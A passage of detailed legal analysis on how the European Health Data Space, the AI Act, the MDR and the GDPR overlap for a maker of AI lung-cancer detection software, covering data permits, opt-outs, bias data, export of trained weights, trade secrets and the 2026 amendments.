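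The company can avoid this by naming the notified body's auditors in its application. Article 61(2) implies that a permit can mention third parties, and Article 67 requires the application to identify the people who will have access but doesn't require them to be the company's employees. Recital 74 describes a similar case, in which users extend a permit so that reviewers of scientific publications can examine the data, and advises users to mention such plans in the original application. Annex VII also provides for remote access with security safeguards, so an auditor can work inside the environment.

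An access body might object that the auditors would be working under the permit of the company they are supposed to assess. The permit could address this by giving the auditors separate read-only accounts that the company cannot monitor or control. The notified body may also want to run its own tests on its own scans, and the application should describe any scans it would bring into the environment.

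If the access body refuses to name the auditors after the company has trained the model, the company cannot give them access without breaching the EHDS. To stay on the market, it has to train a new model on other data. The best argument against a refusal is Article 1(6) of the EHDS, which leaves unaffected EU laws on processing health data to check compliance, such as Annex VII. The access body could still insist that the auditors work inside the secure environment, in which case the two laws would be in tension but would not strictly conflict. The company should get the auditors' names into the permit before it trains anything.

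### Records that outlast the data

The deletion rule also complicates certification, because a permit may expire long before the documentation duties under the MDR and the AI Act end. Those duties last at least ten years, and under the MDR that period begins only when the last unit is sold.

Neither law expressly requires the company to keep the training scans themselves. The technical documentation must describe the data, how the company selected and labelled them, and what the tests showed. The company can export that description if it contains no personal data, which lets it obey all three laws. But deleting the scans weakens later checks. An authority investigating missed cancers in 2045 may be able to read about the scans but not examine them.

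The access body may store the formula for creating the dataset if the company requests it. A dataset rebuilt from the formula could differ from the original, because it would leave out patients who have since opted out, and hospitals may have discarded old records.

A longer permit is more useful. Lehväslaiho and colleagues already expect users to request long extensions, at least until they have published their main findings. The maker of the lung software has a stronger reason to ask, because if the notified body rejects the training data, it has to retrain the model and may need the old scans. The company should request a permit that covers the whole certification procedure, with a margin for delay. The access body can charge more for long storage but may offer a cheaper system with reduced capabilities.

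The company would do better to get the fixed test scans in its retraining plan through a contract with hospitals, which Article 1(8) of the EHDS leaves possible. It could then test every new version on the same scans for as long as the contract and the GDPR allow.

### Patients who opt out

Under Article 71 of the EHDS, patients who have opted out of secondary use can later change their minds. An opt-out applies to every permit the access body issues afterwards, including one for the next version of the software. It does not affect permits already issued, so the company does not have to remove a patient's scans halfway through training.

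Opt-outs make it harder to comply with Article 10 of the AI Act if some groups opt out more than others. Suppose hospitals hold suitable records for 10,000 patients, including 1,000 from an ethnic minority. If 30% of the minority and 5% of the other patients opt out, 9,250 records remain, and the minority's share falls from 10% to 7.6%. If 3% of the minority patients have lung cancer, the number of lung cancer cases from that group falls from 30 to 21.

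The company can give the remaining minority scans more weight in training. This weighting helps less if the people who opted out differ from those who stayed, for example because seriously ill patients are more protective of their records. The company cannot measure that difference, because Article 71(3) bars the access body from processing the missing records even to produce an anonymous statistical answer, but it can compare its dataset with published cancer statistics.

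The company can comply with both laws. Article 10(3) of the AI Act allows a combination of data sets to meet the criteria, so the company can fill the gap from other sources. If it cannot, it has to narrow the software's intended purpose or delay the sale. The phrase "to the best extent possible" applies only to freedom from errors and completeness, so the data must still be sufficiently representative.

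The opt-out prevails over the company's wish for better data. No general principle such as *lex specialis* is needed, because Article 71 of the European Health Data Space Regulation prohibits access to the records of patients who have opted out, while Article 10 of the AI Act leaves the choice of sources to the provider. Member states may create an exception for certain public tasks, including scientific research for important reasons of public interest. Only public bodies, and others that carry out public health tasks or act for a public authority, can use the exception, so it is not available to a company developing a product on its own account.

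The opt-out covers only secondary use under the EHDS, so the company could in principle obtain the same patient's scan through a contract with a hospital, subject to the GDPR. That would undermine the patient's choice. A better way to fill the gap is to work with hospitals that treat many patients from the missing group and ask those patients for consent.

### An error in one patient's record

Article 10 of the AI Act requires a company to remove errors from its training data as far as possible, but Article 61(3) of the EHDS prohibits it from even trying to identify the patients in that data. Suppose a training scan shows an obvious tumour, but the record says that the lungs are healthy. Either the record is wrong or the patient's doctors missed a cancer. The simplest way to find out would be to identify the patient and call the hospital, but trying to do so would expose the company to the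 upper tier of fines.

The company can instead send the patient's code to the access body, which can arrange to trace the record. Recital 57 encourages users to report critical errors in datasets, but Article 61(5) requires the company to report any significant finding about a patient's health, such as a possible missed cancer. The access body then informs the hospital, which tells the patient or the treating doctor, unless the patient has asked not to know. TEHDAS2 has one guideline on this procedure and another on opt-outs, both listed by EP PerMed, a European research partnership.

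The ban and the duty to correct errors are therefore compatible, although this route is slower than direct contact. The access body has no express duty to return a corrected record. If the company gets no answer, it can leave out the scan and document why, which should satisfy a duty that applies only "to the best extent possible".

The ban on re-identification may also stop the company from looking for duplicates. If the same patient appears in both the training and test data, the software may partly recognise the patient instead of the disease, and its measured accuracy will be too high. Overlap like this can easily happen when the company combines EHDS records with scans from a hospital contract. Comparing the images to find matches could link a coded record to a person whose identity the company knows, which a regulator might call an attempt at re-identification.

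The same problem arises after an incident. If a hospital reports that a patient died after the software missed a tumour, the company may want to check whether her earlier scans were in the training data. In both cases it should ask the access body to make the comparison. Article 57 already makes access bodies responsible for combining and preparing datasets, so the company can ask in its application for duplicates to be removed. The ban on re-identification takes priority, and the company can still largely meet Article 10 as long as the access body cooperates.

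### Whether the trained model can leave

To sell the software, the company has to take the trained model out of the secure environment. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, adjusted during training. Some models memorise parts of their training data. If outsiders could recover a patient's data from the weights, the company would be exporting personal data, a breach in the upper tier of fines.

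In Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from it or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. The assessment must consider all means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities have to decide case by case, and will look at how the developer selected the data, trained the model and tested it against attacks.

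The risk depends heavily on the type of model. *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues, 2025) found that image generators trained on medical scans could reproduce scans of real patients. The lung software outputs only a location and a short finding, which reveals much less. However, a hospital that runs the software on its own servers may hold the model weights, so the company also has to consider attacks on the weights themselves.

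One protection is differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise to limit how much any one patient's data can influence the model. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, found that even a very loose privacy setting defeated attempts to reconstruct training images, with a negligible loss of accuracy. A loose setting gives a weaker guarantee against the simpler attack of testing whether a known patient was in the training data. The method can also make bias worse, because accuracy can fall most for groups with little training data (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, 2019). A company that uses differential privacy for the lung software should measure accuracy for women again afterwards.

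The company would take a risk under the EHDS by arguing that coded data are not personal in its hands because it does not hold the key. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025, case C-413/23 P), the CJEU accepted that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, but Article 74 of the EHDS treats the user as a controller of personal data even though someone else holds the key. A scan combined with a rare diagnosis might also identify a patient without any key.

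The EHDS requires access bodies to review exports but prescribes no method. According to Lehväslaiho and colleagues, the difficulty of review ranges from straightforward, for program code or large aggregated tables, to "outright impossible" for complex mixtures of data. To check everything thoroughly, an access body would need experts in every field of health research. Lehväslaiho and colleagues suggest training users, giving them automated feedback and storing a copy of every export so that the access body can investigate later if it becomes suspicious. HIC Services' *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*, written for a British trusted research environment, suggests that researchers list the steps they took to reduce the risk of disclosure, such as checking whether a model fits its training examples too closely (overfitting).

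An access body would go too far if it refused to release any weights as a precaution. Article 53 permits the training of algorithms in medical devices, and a company cannot put a model into a device if the model may never leave the environment. This permission is in tension with the export ban, and a court should read the two together, so that weights may leave if they pass the EDPB's test but not otherwise, however much the company has spent on training.

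The company should therefore agree on a set of attack tests with the access body before training and include the results in its download request. It should request only the versions it needs, since every export adds risk and gives the reviewers more work. Approval may not be final, because attacks improve. If a new technique recovered patients' data from the weights in 2035, the company might have to recall software that was lawful when it left the environment.

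### Sensitive data for correcting bias

All the scans are sensitive data under the GDPR. For ordinary training, the company combines its GDPR legal basis with the safeguards that the EHDS provides for special categories. Article 4a of the AI Act offers a separate route for using such data to detect and correct bias. According to recital 9 of the amending act, the European Union wanted this route to be available from the AI Act's general date of application so that companies could prepare before the high-risk duties begin.

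Article 4a matters most for characteristics such as ethnic origin, which the company does not need in order to find tumours. A patient's sex is not in itself a special category. The company must meet all six conditions in Article 4a(1).

| Condition | Fit with the secure environment |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. | Good. The access body asks a similar question before it supplies pseudonymised data. |
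| (b) Technical limits on reuse and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, protect the data. | Good. The data arrive with codes instead of names, and the permit limits their use. |
| (c) Strict, documented access controls ensure that only authorised people with confidentiality obligations see the data. | Good. The environment has personal accounts and access logs. |
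| (d) The company does not transmit or transfer the data to other parties or let them have access. | Doubtful, because the access body runs the environment and the notified body may inspect the data. |
| (e) The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. | Partial. This may require deletion long before the permit expires. |
| (f) The company's processing records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do. | Good. The company can reuse the reasons from its application. |

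Condition (d) should not exclude the access body. Under Article 74 of the EHDS, the access body acts as the company's processor when it provides the environment, and a processor is not a third party under the GDPR. The notified body, however, acts independently of the company, so a strict reading of condition (d) would stop it from seeing the sensitive data that Annex VII allows it to inspect. This conflict is within the AI Act, so the EHDS cannot resolve it.

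The amended Article 10(1), as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, includes Article 4a(1) among the criteria that data sets must meet, and the notified body has to assess those criteria. Barring it from the data in every case would make little sense, so a court could hold that "other parties" does not include a body with a legal right of inspection. To reduce the risk, the company can keep ethnic origin in a separate file, show the auditors only group results at first, and open the file only if those results are not enough.

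Condition (e) is stricter than the EHDS. If the company corrects the bias in 2031 but its permit runs until 2036, it has to ask for the sensitive data to be deleted five years early. It can obey both laws because the EHDS sets only a latest date for deletion. However, the company will need data on ethnic origin again for the next version of the software, to check that the bias has not returned. The permit should therefore allow the access body to supply the data again for a new check with its own written justification.

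Even then, the results may be hard to export from the secure processing environment. If the test data contain only eight cancers from one minority, reporting that the software found five of them could reveal something about an identifiable patient, and the health data access body may withhold the figure. Article 13 of the AI Act is flexible about performance figures for specific groups, so the company can publish one figure for several groups together. The notified body's auditors can see the separate figures inside the environment.

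## The manufacturer's own duty to share health data

The EHDS places duties on every "health data holder", a term that covers most makers of medical software, so a company that seeks hospitals' records for its next model may also receive requests from other companies for its own data. From 26 March 2029, a rival can apply for data held by the maker of the lung software. Neither the permitted purposes in Article 53 nor the prohibited uses in Article 54 exclude an applicant that is developing a competing product.

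### Who is a holder

The legal blog Inside Privacy points out that companies developing products for the health sector can be health data holders under Article 2(2)(t) of the EHDS. Such a company is a holder if it also controls health data. For personal data, this means it has the right or duty to process them as a controller, for purposes such as research, innovation or patient safety. For non-personal data, the company only needs to be able to make them available through the design of its product.

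The maker of the lung software is a holder of the scans it obtained from hospitals by contract, because it decided to train its model on them. It is not a holder of scans it only stores for a hospital, which controls them and has to answer any request for them. One server can contain both kinds, so the company needs to record its role for each file.

Article 50 exempts individuals and microenterprises from the duty to share data. Microenterprises are firms with fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €2 million. Member States can extend the duty to these firms by national law, and must notify the Commission of such laws by 26 March 2029. A start-up loses the exemption once it outgrows these limits, which may be when its data start to interest rivals.

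### What the company has to share

Article 51 lists the categories of data that holders must make available, and a maker of diagnostic software is likely to have data in several of them.

| Data the company may hold | Category in Article 51 | Duty begins |
|---|---|---|
| Scans and biopsy results copied from hospital records | Data from electronic health records | 26 March 2029 |
| Findings the software produces about patients | Data that medical devices generate automatically | 26 March 2029 |
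| A register of patients whose scans the software has read | Registries for medical devices | 26 March 2029 |
| Data from studies of the software on patients | Clinical investigations under the MDR | 26 March 2031 |
| Genetic profiles of patients | Human genetic and genomic data | 26 March 2031 |

A clinical investigation is a study in which a manufacturer tests a device on people. According to recital 56, the duty covers data from an investigation only once it has ended. Article 51 sets no limit on the age of the data, so the duty can cover an investigation that ended in 2024 if the company still has the records. Software and trained models are not on the list, so the company should not have to hand over the model.

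Before anyone applies for data, the company must send the access body a description of its datasets for the public catalogue. It must check at least once a year that the description is still accurate. When an access body requests data under a permit, the company normally has three months to provide it, the same as a hospital. The applicant's fee can include the company's costs of preparing the data. Under recital 69, the company should not put applicants off by charging unjustified fees or insisting on joint publication.

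Breaches of these duties fall into the lower tier of EHDS fines. Unlike the AI Act, the EHDS has no reduced maximum for small firms, so a company with 15 staff and a turnover of €5 million could in theory be fined €10 million. Any fine must be proportionate, however. The access body can also charge a penalty for each day of delay. The Commission's guidelines on these penalties are not due until March 2032, three years after the duty begins.

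### Trade secrets

The scans are hardly secret, since the hospitals have them too, but the company's advantage may lie in what it added. For example, if it paid radiologists to spend two years outlining every tumour on 60,000 scans, a rival with access to the outlines could skip that work.

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) calls the EHDS "a potential reallocation of informational power" for companies whose competitive edge depends on such datasets. The pharmaceutical industry federation makes a similar point in EFPIA's *Safeguarding intellectual property and trade secrets in the European Health Data Space*, which warns that the duties could reach privately held or pre-commercial data. Both concerns are justified, because Article 52 of the EHDS does not exempt trade secrets. It sets out a procedure for sharing them:

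1. The holder must make protected data available under the same rules as other data.
2. It tells the access body which parts of a dataset contain trade secrets or intellectual property and why they need protection. It does this when it describes the dataset or, at the latest, after it receives a request.
3. The access body decides which legal, organisational and technical measures are necessary.
4. It may make access conditional on those measures, including a contract between the holder and the user. The Commission will recommend model terms, which are not binding.
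5. If a serious risk of infringement remains that no measure can satisfactorily address, the access body must refuse access and give the applicant its reasons.

The holder can object but cannot refuse. JD Supra's *Preparing for the European Health Data Space* describes this protection as a weaker version of the one in the Data Act, the EU's general law on data from connected products. Under that Act, a holder can itself refuse to disclose a trade secret in exceptional cases, if it shows that serious economic damage is highly likely. The Act also bars users from using the data they receive to build a competing connected product.

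Recital 60 of the EHDS suggests several safeguards. The access body could give the rival the scans and biopsy results but not the outlines. It could also let the rival's program train on the outlines in the secure environment without letting the rival's staff see them. The second option keeps the outlines confidential, but the company still loses much of its advantage because the rival's program learns from them. The company should therefore explain to the access body how a competitor would benefit from using the data as well as from seeing them.

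The industry association DIGITALEUROPE warns in *Safeguarding IP and trade secrets in the EHDS* (2025) that national access bodies may differ in how they apply Article 52. It asks for these bodies to have specialist trade secret teams and for a way to mark how confidential each dataset and its description are. Marking descriptions is reasonable because a public catalogue entry for scans of one rare disease could reveal which product a manufacturer is planning.

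Article 60(5) could do more damage if courts read it literally. It requires holders of non-personal data to provide "unrestricted access for all users" through trusted open databases. A table showing how often the lung software misses tumours on each type of scanner contains no personal data but would be very useful to rivals. If Article 60(5) applied to the table, the company would have to publish it, and the steps in Article 52 for protecting trade secrets would be pointless for non-personal data. Article 52 should take priority because it covers all protected health data and deals specifically with trade secrets.

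The MDR and the AI Act also protect trade secrets, mainly by requiring authorities, notified bodies and others who apply these laws to keep confidential what they learn in doing so (Article 109 of the MDR and Article 78 of the AI Act). Article 78 expressly includes source code. A notified body cannot pass the company's technical file to a rival, but neither article exempts the company's own datasets from the EHDS.

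If a device authority such as France's ANSM is itself a data holder, it could have to share data that Article 109 of the MDR requires it to keep confidential. Recital 55 of the EHDS includes regulators among those who collect health data, and the authority may have patient data from the company's investigation. Article 68(2) of the EHDS reduces this problem by requiring access bodies to consider the risk to confidential data in regulators' databases, and to grant a permit only if that risk is sufficiently mitigated. An access body that applied this carefully would usually request the data from the company, which could then use the procedure in Article 52.

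The duty to share data is in tension with trade secret protection, but the two do not strictly conflict. Article 1(3) of the EHDS leaves the EU's Trade Secrets Directive unaffected, and that directive treats a disclosure as lawful if EU law requires it. The company's weakest point is timing. Article 81 lets it complain if it believes the access body's safeguards are inadequate, but does not suspend the deadline for supplying the data. Winning the complaint is of little use once a rival has seen the data, so the company may have to ask a national court for an urgent order.

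### Promises to participants in a clinical investigation

Suppose the company tested the software on 900 patients in 2027 and promised in the consent form that nobody would use their data for any other purpose. In 2031 an access body requests the data for a university's study of lung scarring.

The promise does not release the company from its duty to supply data. Recital 52 treats this duty as a legal obligation under the GDPR and prevents member states from requiring patients' consent for secondary use under the EHDS. National ethics rules can still prohibit a harmful project, but recital 62 excludes ethics rules about consent. The MDR requires the company to obtain informed consent to the investigation and protect the confidentiality of the records. The company can meet both requirements while supplying coded data to a secure environment.

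The company would be breaking its promise, but none of the three regulations requires it to do otherwise. If participants relied on contract or national law, the EHDS would prevail over both. Their position is somewhat better for genetic data and biobank samples, because Article 51(4) allows member states to set stricter safeguards for these, perhaps including a consent requirement.

Participants in a clinical investigation can opt out of secondary use, but their opt-out may not take effect in the manufacturer's copy of the data. The manufacturer normally receives coded data, and the hospitals keep the key. Article 71(3) of the EHDS excludes a person's data only if the data can be identified as theirs in the dataset, and Article 71(8) does not oblige a data holder to collect more information just to identify that person. The manufacturer could solve this by arranging for the hospitals to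 pass on the codes of participants who have opted out.

JD Supra's article suggests that, without guidance to the contrary, the broad wording of the EHDS covers data from all of an EU-based sponsor's investigation sites, including those outside the EU. A participant in Japan would then have data in the EHDS but probably no practical way to opt out, because each member state runs its own opt-out system.

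Companies should stop making such promises now, because an investigation that begins in 2026 will probably end by 2031. In the consent form, they can explain that EU law may require them to share coded data for research, and how to opt out.

### Sensitive data collected to correct bias

The most serious of the three problems concerns sensitive data used to correct bias. Article 4a(1)(d) of the AI Act allows a company to use such data for this purpose only if they are not "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". The EHDS can require the same company to supply the same data to an access body, which will let other companies work on them.

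HIV status falls more clearly within the EHDS than ethnic origin, the usual example of data for bias correction. The EHDS defines personal electronic health data as data concerning health and genetic data, so ethnic origin may lie partly outside it. People with HIV have more lung infections, and the scars can hide a tumour. In 2030 the company obtains the HIV status of 4,000 patients from its partner hospitals to check whether the software misses more cancers in this group. It does not need this data to train the software for other patients, so it relies on Article 4a. A few months later, an access body issues a permit to a rival and asks the company for the scans and the patients' HIV status.

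Read literally, the two provisions strictly conflict, because obeying either one breaches the other. They bind the same company, concern the same act and apply at the same time, as Munzer requires. The company could have avoided the conflict by not collecting the data, since Article 4a is only a permission. But Article 10 of the AI Act requires it to look for bias, and it may have had no other effective way to check this group. Once it has the data, neither provision leaves it any discretion.

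More details about each patient make bias easier to detect but also make the patient easier to identify. *Balancing Bias Mitigation and Data Protection in AI-Driven Healthcare* (Doğan, 2025) describes this as an "identification paradox", which helps to explain why lawmakers attached such a strict condition. Doğan cites research suggesting that 15 demographic attributes are enough to single out 99.98% of Americans. Replacing names with codes therefore protects patients less in a dataset built to detect bias than in most others.

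### Can both provisions apply?

A court would first look for an interpretation that lets the company obey both rules. The simplest is to apply condition (d) only to data that the company processes under the exception in Article 4a. The company holds the scans on another legal basis, so it would have to supply them but could leave out the HIV status column. Without this limit, a company could withhold its entire dataset from rivals by running one bias test on it.

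The rival may not need the company's copy of the HIV column. The hospitals that supplied the data are also holders, and they keep HIV status in their patient records for ordinary treatment. Condition (d) does not bind them, so the access body can request HIV status from them and link it to the scans. This almost fully serves the purpose of the EHDS, but it takes more work and may fail if a hospital has closed or has deleted its records.

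The company could also anonymise the data before supplying them, as recital 72 of the EHDS allows. If the rival needs only a table of how many cancers occurred in patients with and without HIV, nobody outside the company has to see sensitive personal data. Anonymisation does not help if the permit requires individual coded records.

Another interpretation would let the EHDS apply in full. Supplying data to an access body is a separate operation with its own legal basis, so one could argue that the conditions in Article 4a govern only the company's work on bias. Under this reading, condition (d) would still stop the company from selling the data or passing them to a contractor. The argument is serious and has some policy support, since the rival's software may have the same weakness in patients with HIV. But condition (d) applies to the data themselves and excludes access by other parties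 without exception. It would give patients little protection if any other law could grant outsiders access.

The access body is an "other party" because Article 74 of the EHDS makes it a controller in its own right when it collects data from a holder. It is a user's processor only when it provides the secure environment.

### Which provision yields

In the few remaining cases, the company holds sensitive health data solely under Article 4a, an access body requests them in coded form, and no hospital can supply them instead. A court would then have to decide which provision prevails.

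The best guide is Article 1(3) of the EHDS, which leaves unaffected other EU rules on sharing health data and "requirements related to the processing of data in relation to electronic health data". Condition (d) fits that description, at least when the data concern health. The AI Act has no comparable clause protecting the EHDS duty to share. This suggests that the AI Act prevails, so the company should withhold the HIV column.

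A lawyer could object that Article 1(5) protects the AI Act only as regards security, so the European Union meant to protect nothing else in it. However, Article 1(5) deals with a different subject, products that interact with record systems, and the list of laws in Article 1(3) is not exhaustive. A second objection is that lawmakers wrote detailed rules for trade secrets in Article 52 and none for bias data, which could mean that they wanted no exception there. It is more likely that they did not think of the problem.

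The general principles mostly support the same result. Article 4a is the more specific provision because it covers a small set of data that a company holds for one purpose, whereas Article 60 of the EHDS covers nearly all health data held by nearly all holders. The order of adoption helps little because the date of Article 4a's first paragraph is open to dispute. The Charter's protection of personal data also favours condition (d), particularly since patients did not give their data to the company for general research.

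The company is therefore probably allowed to withhold data it processes only under Article 4a. This conclusion is stronger where the hospitals can supply the same information, because an access body then has little reason to insist on getting it from the company. It is weakest for data that only the company holds, such as patients' answers to its own questionnaire.

Official guidance may not arrive in time. HealthAI's *Translating the EU AI Act into Action* (2026) observes that the infrastructure for applying the rules is arriving later than the obligations themselves. The Commission's 2027 guidelines on the AI Act and product laws are not required to address this question, but the EHDS Board could do so in one of its written contributions. The issue may also arise more often than lawmakers expected. *Is more data always better?*, an article on bias in medical AI, argues that policymakers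 should have been more ambitious about controlling bias after a system is in use. A company that followed this advice would keep collecting sensitive data for as long as it sold the software.

The company can prepare by storing data for bias correction separately and recording that it holds them only under Article 4a. It should also set the deletion date in advance, because a company that deletes data shortly after receiving a request could appear to be obstructing the access body.

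When a request arrives, the company should supply on time whatever data it can share and explain in writing why it is withholding the rest. If the access body finds a breach, it must give the company a chance to respond within a period of no more than four weeks. The possible fines are another reason for caution about sharing, since the GDPR's maximum for unlawful processing of sensitive data is twice the EHDS maximum for failing to supply data. If the access body still orders the company to hand over the data, the company should challenge the order in court, because ignoring it would move the case into the upper tier of EHDS fines.

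## Changing the law to remove the overlaps

Interpretation and the rules on precedence deal with one pair of provisions at a time, usually after a company has had to guess which to follow. Lawmakers can prevent such conflicts by deciding in advance that only one law governs a given point. The European Union did this for machinery in July 2026 but declined to do it for medical devices. By December its institutions were reconsidering it for medical devices as part of the revision of the MDR.

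### What a move to Section B would change

The MDR is in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so the maker of the lung software must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. If lawmakers moved the MDR to Section B, very little of the Act would still apply to the software. For Section B products, Article 2(2), as amended in July 2026, keeps only the classification rule in Article 6(1), an article on testing in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112. The articles on sandboxes apply only once the product law contains the AI requirements.

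Products covered by Section B are still meant to face AI requirements. According to recital 27 of the amending act, the product laws in Section B will incorporate counterparts to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course". For machinery, the Commission must add counterparts to those articles, and to the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, to the Machinery Regulation. The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028, the day the AI Act's high-risk duties begin for products such as medical devices. According to recital 42, this is meant to avoid a legal gap.

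The table shows what would happen to the lung software if lawmakers copied the machinery model.

| Subject | Section A, as now | Section B, on the machinery model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical requirements (Articles 8 to 15) | Apply directly, alongside the MDR | The Commission writes counterparts into the MDR |
| Quality system, logs, monitoring, incident reports | Apply directly | The Commission writes counterparts into the MDR |
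| The hospital's duties (Article 26) | Apply directly | No counterpart, unless lawmakers add one |
| Permission to use sensitive data against bias (Article 4a) | Available | Lapses, unless lawmakers restore it |
| Fines | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Whatever each Member State sets under the MDR |

The machinery model transfers the provider's duties but not the deployer's. This omission matters particularly in medicine because the MDR has few rules for hospitals. A hospital would no longer have an EU duty to appoint competent people to oversee the lung software, check that the input data are suitable, or tell radiologists that it is introducing the system.

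On a literal reading of Article 2(2), moving devices to Section B would mean that the company could no longer rely on Article 4a to examine whether its software works equally well for patients of different ethnic origin. It would need another basis under the GDPR. The strict conflict between Article 4a and the duty to share data under the EHDS would also disappear, but only because the company had lost its permission to hold the data. Lawmakers who want to move devices to Section B should therefore say expressly that Article 4a continues to apply.

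### How medical devices stayed in Section A

The Commission did not propose the move in its Digital Omnibus of late 2025. According to *AI Act deal lands* (2026), a statement from the trade association MedTech Europe, the Omnibus proposal reaffirmed that the AI Act applies across sectors and, for devices, only delayed the high-risk duties.

The European Parliament went further in March 2026 and wanted to move the AI requirements for devices into the MDR, so that manufacturers would have a single route to compliance. *MEPs Vote To Delay And Simplify AI Act Rules For Medical Devices* (Underwood, 2026) reported a vote on 20 March. The full Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March and sent the file to negotiations with the Council, according to *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, a summary by the Portuguese technology institute IPN.

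Parliament did not present its position as deregulation. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* welcomed it for keeping the safeguards on human oversight, transparency, robustness, data governance and logging, and for having the existing notified bodies check them within the MDR procedure.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, wanted to keep applying both laws in parallel. On 7 May the negotiators reached a political agreement that largely followed the Council's position on devices. According to MedTech Europe, industrial AI was exempted after sustained pressure from Germany, while medical devices were not. The final text, which Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July, moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B and left the MDR in Section A.

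The recitals do not fully explain why machinery and medical devices are treated differently. Recital 42 justifies the move for machinery by the "specific nature" of the sector and by possible overlaps between the two laws. Recital 37 states that the AI Act complements the product laws "without duplicating them". Both can be true, but the AI Act's overlaps with the MDR are at least as easy to find as its overlaps with machinery law. One practical difference is that the MDR was already under revision, so the Council could refuse the move in May while leaving the question open.

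### Article 2(13), clause by clause

Lawmakers offered a smaller remedy for Section A products. The new Article 2(13) of the AI Act allows the Commission to limit individual duties where a product law already protects people equally well. Its effect on clinical AI depends on details of its wording.

Article 2(13) covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), the product route. It covers the lung software but not a program that only sorts emergency patients by the urgency that nurses have assigned, which is high-risk only through Annex III. A triage program that is also a medical device falls under both routes, and Article 2(13) does not settle whether a limitation granted under the product route also relieves the program of the same duty under Annex III.

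The Commission can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act. These include risk management, training data, logs, human oversight, the quality system, corrective action, and the duties of importers and distributors. The range excludes Article 16, which among other things requires providers to meet EU accessibility rules for people with disabilities. It also excludes the hospital's duties in Article 26, the combined assessment in Article 43 and incident reporting in Article 73.

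Under Article 2(13), the Commission may limit only "specific" duties, and only "where and to the extent that" the conditions are met. It could remove part of a duty for one group of products, but it could not release all medical devices from the whole list. That would amount to moving them to Section B without a vote.

**Equivalent protection.** Condition (a) requires the product law to "lay down" requirements that give the same or better protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights". The MDR itself must therefore contain those requirements. MDCG recommendations and good practice by notified bodies should not count, because manufacturers are free to depart from them.

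Many AI Act duties protect both safety and fundamental rights, but the MDR is much stronger on safety than on rights. Because of the word "or", equivalence on safety alone might be enough for the Commission to limit a duty that matters to some patients mainly as protection against discrimination.

Condition (b) prevents this because a limitation may not reduce the overall level of protection under the AI Act. Together, the conditions allow the Commission to remove the part of a duty that concerns safety when the MDR covers it, but not the part that concerns rights.

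The Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that name the systems and duties concerned and set the terms. Until such an act applies, a manufacturer cannot ignore an AI Act duty because it considers the MDR equivalent. Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. An act adopted on the last day might therefore take effect only in February 2028, six months before the duties begin for devices. If the Commission is late, as the standards bodies were, the duties apply in full.

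Delegated acts rank below the regulations, so the CJEU could annul one that limited a duty without meeting both conditions. A company that had dropped its bias tests because of such an act would then have to reconstruct them for a product already on sale. This risk grows as the Commission limits duties further.

### Corrective action and training data

Two of the duties within reach of Article 2(13) show how differently the conditions can work out.

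Article 20 of the AI Act requires the provider of a non-compliant system to correct or withdraw it and to inform distributors, importers and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also inform the authorities. Article 10(12) of the MDR places nearly the same duties on device manufacturers, in similar wording. If an update to the lung software makes it overlook small tumours, the company has to do the same things under both laws.

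Even the duties to correct defects do not fully overlap. If an update leaves the readings correct but stops the software from logging events, the device may still comply with the MDR, which has no general rule on logs of use. Only Article 20 of the AI Act would then require a correction. The Commission could therefore limit Article 20 only where the same defect also breaches the MDR. Patients would lose nothing, because the MDR would still require the correction.

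Equivalence is much harder to establish for Article 10, on training data. Industry could argue that the MDR's clinical evaluation achieves the same result, because a manufacturer must show that the device works in its intended patients. A good clinical evaluation should reveal whether the lung software misses more cancers in women.

Clinical evaluation measures the finished product, whereas Article 10 of the AI Act also covers how the company collected and labelled its data, which assumptions it made and which groups are missing. It also requires a search for bias that could lead to discrimination. A device can have a favourable balance of benefit and risk for women and still serve them noticeably worse than men. The MDR has no equivalent list of requirements, so condition (a) is not met for most of Article 10, and limiting the article would probably also breach condition (b).

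The example of corrective action also suggests that Article 2(13) will save companies less than they might hope. Where the MDR closely matches an AI Act duty, a company can already satisfy both with one action and one document under Article 8(2). Limiting the AI Act duty would spare it some paperwork, some of the notified body's time and the risk of a second fine for the same failure. The expensive duties have no MDR counterpart, so the Commission cannot limit them.

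### The 2027 guidelines and the gap around the EHDS

The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027, one day before the deadline for the delegated acts. Under Recital 37, the guidelines should explain how companies can use Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3) to integrate AI requirements into their existing documentation, risk management and quality systems. The Commission would do well to prepare the guidelines and the delegated acts together, because the delegated acts will determine which duties remain to be integrated and could make the guidelines out of date within a day.

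Neither tool covers the European Health Data Space (EHDS). Article 2(13) applies only to overlaps between the AI Act and the laws listed in Section A of Annex I, which do not include the EHDS. The Commission therefore cannot use the EHDS requirement that record systems log access as a reason to relax the AI Act's rules on logs, nor can it adjust the Act's security requirements to match those for connected devices. The guidelines have the same limit.

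The Commission also cannot resolve the strict conflict between condition (d) of Article 4a and the EHDS duty to share data. Article 4a is not among Articles 9 to 15 or 17 to 25, and a delegated act could not change the EHDS. Only Parliament and the Council can resolve the conflict, and a single sentence exempting data held solely under Article 4a from the duty to share in Article 60 of the EHDS would be enough. The hospitals would remain responsible for supplying the same information.

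### The Commission's proposal to revise the MDR

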